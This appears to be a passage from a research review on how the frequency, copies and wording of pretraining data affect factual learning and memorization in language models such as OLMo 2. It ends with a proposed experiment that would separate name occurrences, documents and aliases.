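Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made smaller changes to the pretraining of OLMo 2. They picked facts that the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models had first answered correctly at a certain checkpoint. They then went back to an earlier checkpoint, replaced documents in the batches between the two, and trained again from there. Even runs on identical batches gave slightly different results, which they attribute to splitting the work across many processors, so they ran each condition five times.

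Replacing every document that contained both the subject and the object (0.5% to 4.7% of all documents) lowered accuracy on these facts, but accuracy stayed 31 to 67 points above the score from always giving a relation's most common answer. Replacing every document that contained either one stopped the models from learning the facts at all, but this meant replacing 17% to 44% of the documents. Moving documents that contained both forward from later batches helped the models learn facts sooner, but not all of them.

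Co-occurrence therefore affects learning, but it isn't the whole cause. The models may have learned part of each fact from earlier batches, since the experiment changed only 150 or 500 steps of training. Documents that mention only one of the two names could also matter, as the results on entity frequency in an earlier section suggest. Replacing up to 44% of a batch changes too many other things to show whether these explanations are right.

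Nadkarni and colleagues also compared two ways of finding the documents behind an answer to a multiple-choice question. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the question, while DPR, a form of dense vector search, compares meanings. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 89.8% on the questions it had learned. Its score fell to 48.3% after the researchers replaced BM25's top-ranked documents, and to 59.4% after they replaced DPR's. Replacing BM25's documents made the bigger difference in all six combinations of model and test. This is the opposite of what someone who favors counting meanings would expect, although the comparison also depends on how much text each method replaced.

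### Evening out how often countries appear

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* changes how unevenly a corpus spreads its mentions over entities. It tests models on completing sentences such as "By total area, among the two countries France and Brazil, the larger country is". Brazil is much larger, but France has about three times as many mentions in OLMo 2's corpus. Naming the more frequently mentioned country is a reasonable guess in general, because log mentions and log area correlate at 0.62 across countries.

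A model could answer by frequency, by position (always naming the first country, or always the second) or by comparing areas. To tell these apart, the researchers fitted a logistic regression at each checkpoint to predict the model's answers from the ratio of the two cumulative counts, the order of the names and the ratio of the areas. They removed one of the three factors at a time. A larger drop in the regression's accuracy meant that the model's answers depended more on the removed factor.

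The models had 163 million parameters and trained on about a billion tokens, twice through, with three random seeds. Models this small don't learn the task from natural text, so the researchers mixed in synthetic sentences that state the right answer in the format of the test. They tried four ratios:

| Share of synthetic text | Answers by frequency | Answers by position | Answers by area |
|---|---|---|---|
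| 0% | peak at step 200, gone by step 1,000 | take over and stay | never |
| 0.01% | the same | take over and stay | never |
| 0.1% | the same | for a short middle phase | from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | the same | no such phase | within the first 1,000 steps |

With 1% synthetic text, the models also correctly compared the areas of 4,644 country pairs left out of the synthetic sentences, so the models hadn't just memorized the answers.

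The amount of synthetic text made no difference to the early frequency phase. The distribution of mentions did. Natural text is roughly Zipfian, which means that a few names take most of the mentions and a long tail of names gets very few. Keeping synthetic text at 0.1%, the researchers made the natural text, the synthetic text or both nearly uniform:

| Natural text | Synthetic text | Mentions of the most common country per mention of the rarest | Frequency phase | Answers by area |
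|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zipfian | Zipfian | 6,800 | strong | weakest |
| Zipfian | uniform | 320 | strong | in between |
| uniform | Zipfian | 65 | much weaker | in between |
| uniform | uniform | 11 | almost gone | earliest and strongest |

Questions about countries' economic output gave the same pattern, but for questions about which of two people was born later, the frequency phase was strong whenever the *synthetic* text was Zipfian. The researchers suggest this is because natural text mentions people so rarely. The most frequently mentioned person in their sample appeared 9,598 times, compared with 165,998 times for the most frequently mentioned country.

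Part of the result follows from how the test works. If all countries have about the same count, a model that favors frequent names has hardly any differences to act on, and the regression has hardly any to detect. The models also learned to compare areas sooner, which is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the frequency measure. But the uniform text also covered different subjects. To even out the counts, the researchers had to pick sequences with less about American politics, for example, and more about Madagascar, and they acknowledge that they couldn't control for this.

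Models trained on Zipfian data never fully lost their bias toward frequent countries. Late in training, they were still more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent country.

The researchers then looked for the same phases in OLMo 2, which was trained only on natural text. Models of all four sizes answered first by frequency and then by position. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never got further. The 13-billion model began to compare areas after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion. Across nine kinds of comparison, each asked in both directions ("larger" and "smaller"), frequency was the main factor in 15 of 18 cases at the 32-billion model's first checkpoint. These include eight of the nine "smaller" questions, for which the more frequent name is usually wrong, so the reliance on frequency didn't reflect partial knowledge of the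 answers.

The first public checkpoints come after billions of tokens, so the researchers also retrained the 1-billion-parameter model from scratch for 1,000 steps. Frequency was the main factor in seven of the nine comparisons from step 200 onward. Nobody changed the larger models' training data, so the evidence that the distribution *causes* the early phase comes only from the small models.

This study manipulated entity frequency, summed over a list of names. An entity's occurrences, documents and co-occurrences all changed together, and the study measured only answers.

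### Varying copies, wording and the size of the corpus

Researchers have more control when they insert invented facts. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), researchers wrote passages about things that don't exist, such as a government of Mars, and resumed the training of OLMo models. They inserted some passages ten times as identical copies, some as ten paraphrases, and some only once, with 100 training steps between insertions. They then measured the probability that the model gave to the correct ending of the original sentence, of a reworded sentence, and of a sentence that combined several parts of the passage.

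Copies raised all three more than paraphrases did, even the reworded sentence. But the model forgot the copies faster, and 2,000 steps after the start the two groups were about level. Both groups had the same number of exposures and differed only in the number of distinct wordings, which mattered less than when the measurement was taken. Forgetting was also faster when the researchers cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128. Ten exposures can therefore have a larger effect in one training run than in another.

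Wei and colleagues, who trained the Hubble models, randomly assigned each inserted text to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, so texts with many copies aren't also better known or easier to learn. For biographies of invented people, an attack on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens had an AUC (where 0.5 is guessing) of 0.54 after one copy, 0.65 after four, 0.90 after 16 and 1.00 after 64.

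In one experiment, the same texts were inserted into a corpus of 100 billion tokens and one of 500 billion. On nearly all tests, memorization grew more slowly with the number of copies when the corpus was larger. A raw count is therefore not enough to compare models that trained on different amounts of text. The copies' share of the corpus or the number of training steps between copies might be a better measure, but the experiment changed both, so it can't separate their effects.

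In another pair of models, every copy of a biography was a different paraphrase. When a prompt gave everything about a person except one fact, the 8-billion-parameter model chose the missing fact correctly 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model that had read exact copies. When the prompt gave only the name, the model that had read paraphrases did better on people whose biographies had many copies. Exact copies seem to help a model complete a familiar text, while varied wording seems to help it connect a fact to a name. Paraphrasing test questions didn't help in the same way, because the models couldn't answer the original questions.

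*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) tests how changing the relative frequency of two grammatical forms affects a model's preference between them. For example, English speakers say "donate the books to the library", not "donate the library the books". The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on text in which either the usual or the unusual form was three times as frequent for ten such verbs. Tripling the usual form strengthened the model's preference for it by 0.73 on their scale, while tripling the unusual one weakened that preference by only 0.29. The experiment tested grammar rather than names, on a small model that had already finished pretraining, so it only hints at what might happen if a corpus used "NYT" three times as often.

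### Looking inside the model

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, changed how often content appeared in training and also examined the models' attention. They trained models with 44 million parameters on invented biographies, each giving a person's birthplace, university, employer and three other details. The models first learned which answers are common overall, then stopped improving for a while before they began to learn facts about individuals.

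To find out what happens during the plateau, the researchers saved a model's attention patterns, which determine how much it draws on each earlier word, and imposed them on a new model as it trained. The new model had no plateau when the patterns came from after the original model's plateau. The original model's attention to the person's name grew during the plateau, so this seems to be when the model builds the connections that let it look up a fact by name.

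The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, but the later phase was slower because the model took longest to learn about the rarest people. Training on a few people first and on everyone afterwards gave the best results, so the order of the data mattered as well as the total.

The entity-comparison study cites this paper for the opposite finding, that a more *balanced* distribution shortens the plateau. The two sets of results may still be compatible, because a model that compares countries needs to know the areas of rare ones too, and uneven data slowed the learning of rare items in both studies.

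Zucchet and colleagues varied the number of biographies per person and never repeated one, so their results aren't due to copies. However, each person had a single name, which appears in all six sentences of their example biography, so ten more biographies like it would add sixty occurrences of the name. They tested attention only with people who appeared equally often. None of the experiments in this section included fitting LREs, so the claim that a higher count causes a better linear representation still rests on correlations.

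### A design that separates occurrences, documents and aliases

A suitable experiment could combine parts of these. It would use 40 invented relations, each linking 25 invented people to answers with different first tokens. Every document would be about 100 tokens long, worded differently from the rest, and would state the fact once and refer to the person four times. The conditions would differ in the number of documents and in how many of the four references use the name:

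| Documents per person | Uses of the name in each | Occurrences of the name |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 250 |
| 250 | 4 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 |

In documents where the name appears once, "she" or "the sculptor" would fill the other places, so that the documents have the same length and content. If LRE quality depends on the number of occurrences, the two conditions with 1,000 occurrences should have equally good LREs. If it depends on the number of documents, the one with 1,000 documents should do better, and repeating the name within a document should add little.

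Testing the effect of aliases would require a second version of each condition, in which half of each person's documents use a pen name. This halves the surface frequency of the main name and leaves entity frequency unchanged. Both versions would also need a few documents saying that each pair of names belongs to one person, so that the model can connect them. If models pool what they learn under different names, the scores should be the same in both versions.

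This makes eight conditions with five relations each. The researcher would assign relations to conditions at random, then train a second model with the assignments changed, so that an easy relation can't favor one condition. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) used another safeguard. It sorted book excerpts into 12 groups of 2,810, with 1 to 128 exposures each, and balanced the groups by how well a model that hadn't trained on the books could predict the excerpts.

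Wei and colleagues' insertion method puts at most one inserted text in each sequence and never splits a text, so the division into sequences wouldn't confound the result. The documents would total about 63 million tokens, somewhat less than the 80 million that Wei and colleagues inserted into 100 billion. The numbers in the table are near the thresholds that Merullo and colleagues found, but the real threshold could be lower because every invented document states its fact, while many natural co-occurrences don't. A pilot could find the right range with little compute, since the 163-million-parameter models in the entity-comparison study each took about two hours on four H100 processors.

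Researchers could also test aliases on real names, using the method of Nadkarni and colleagues. In one experiment, they swapped "he" and "she" in documents that mention certain professions, which reduced the models' gender bias without removing any documents. A researcher could replace "The New York Times" with "NYT" in half of the documents in a stretch of OLMo 2's training, and compare LREs before and after. However, a few hundred steps may be too few to change a representation that the model has built over many more.
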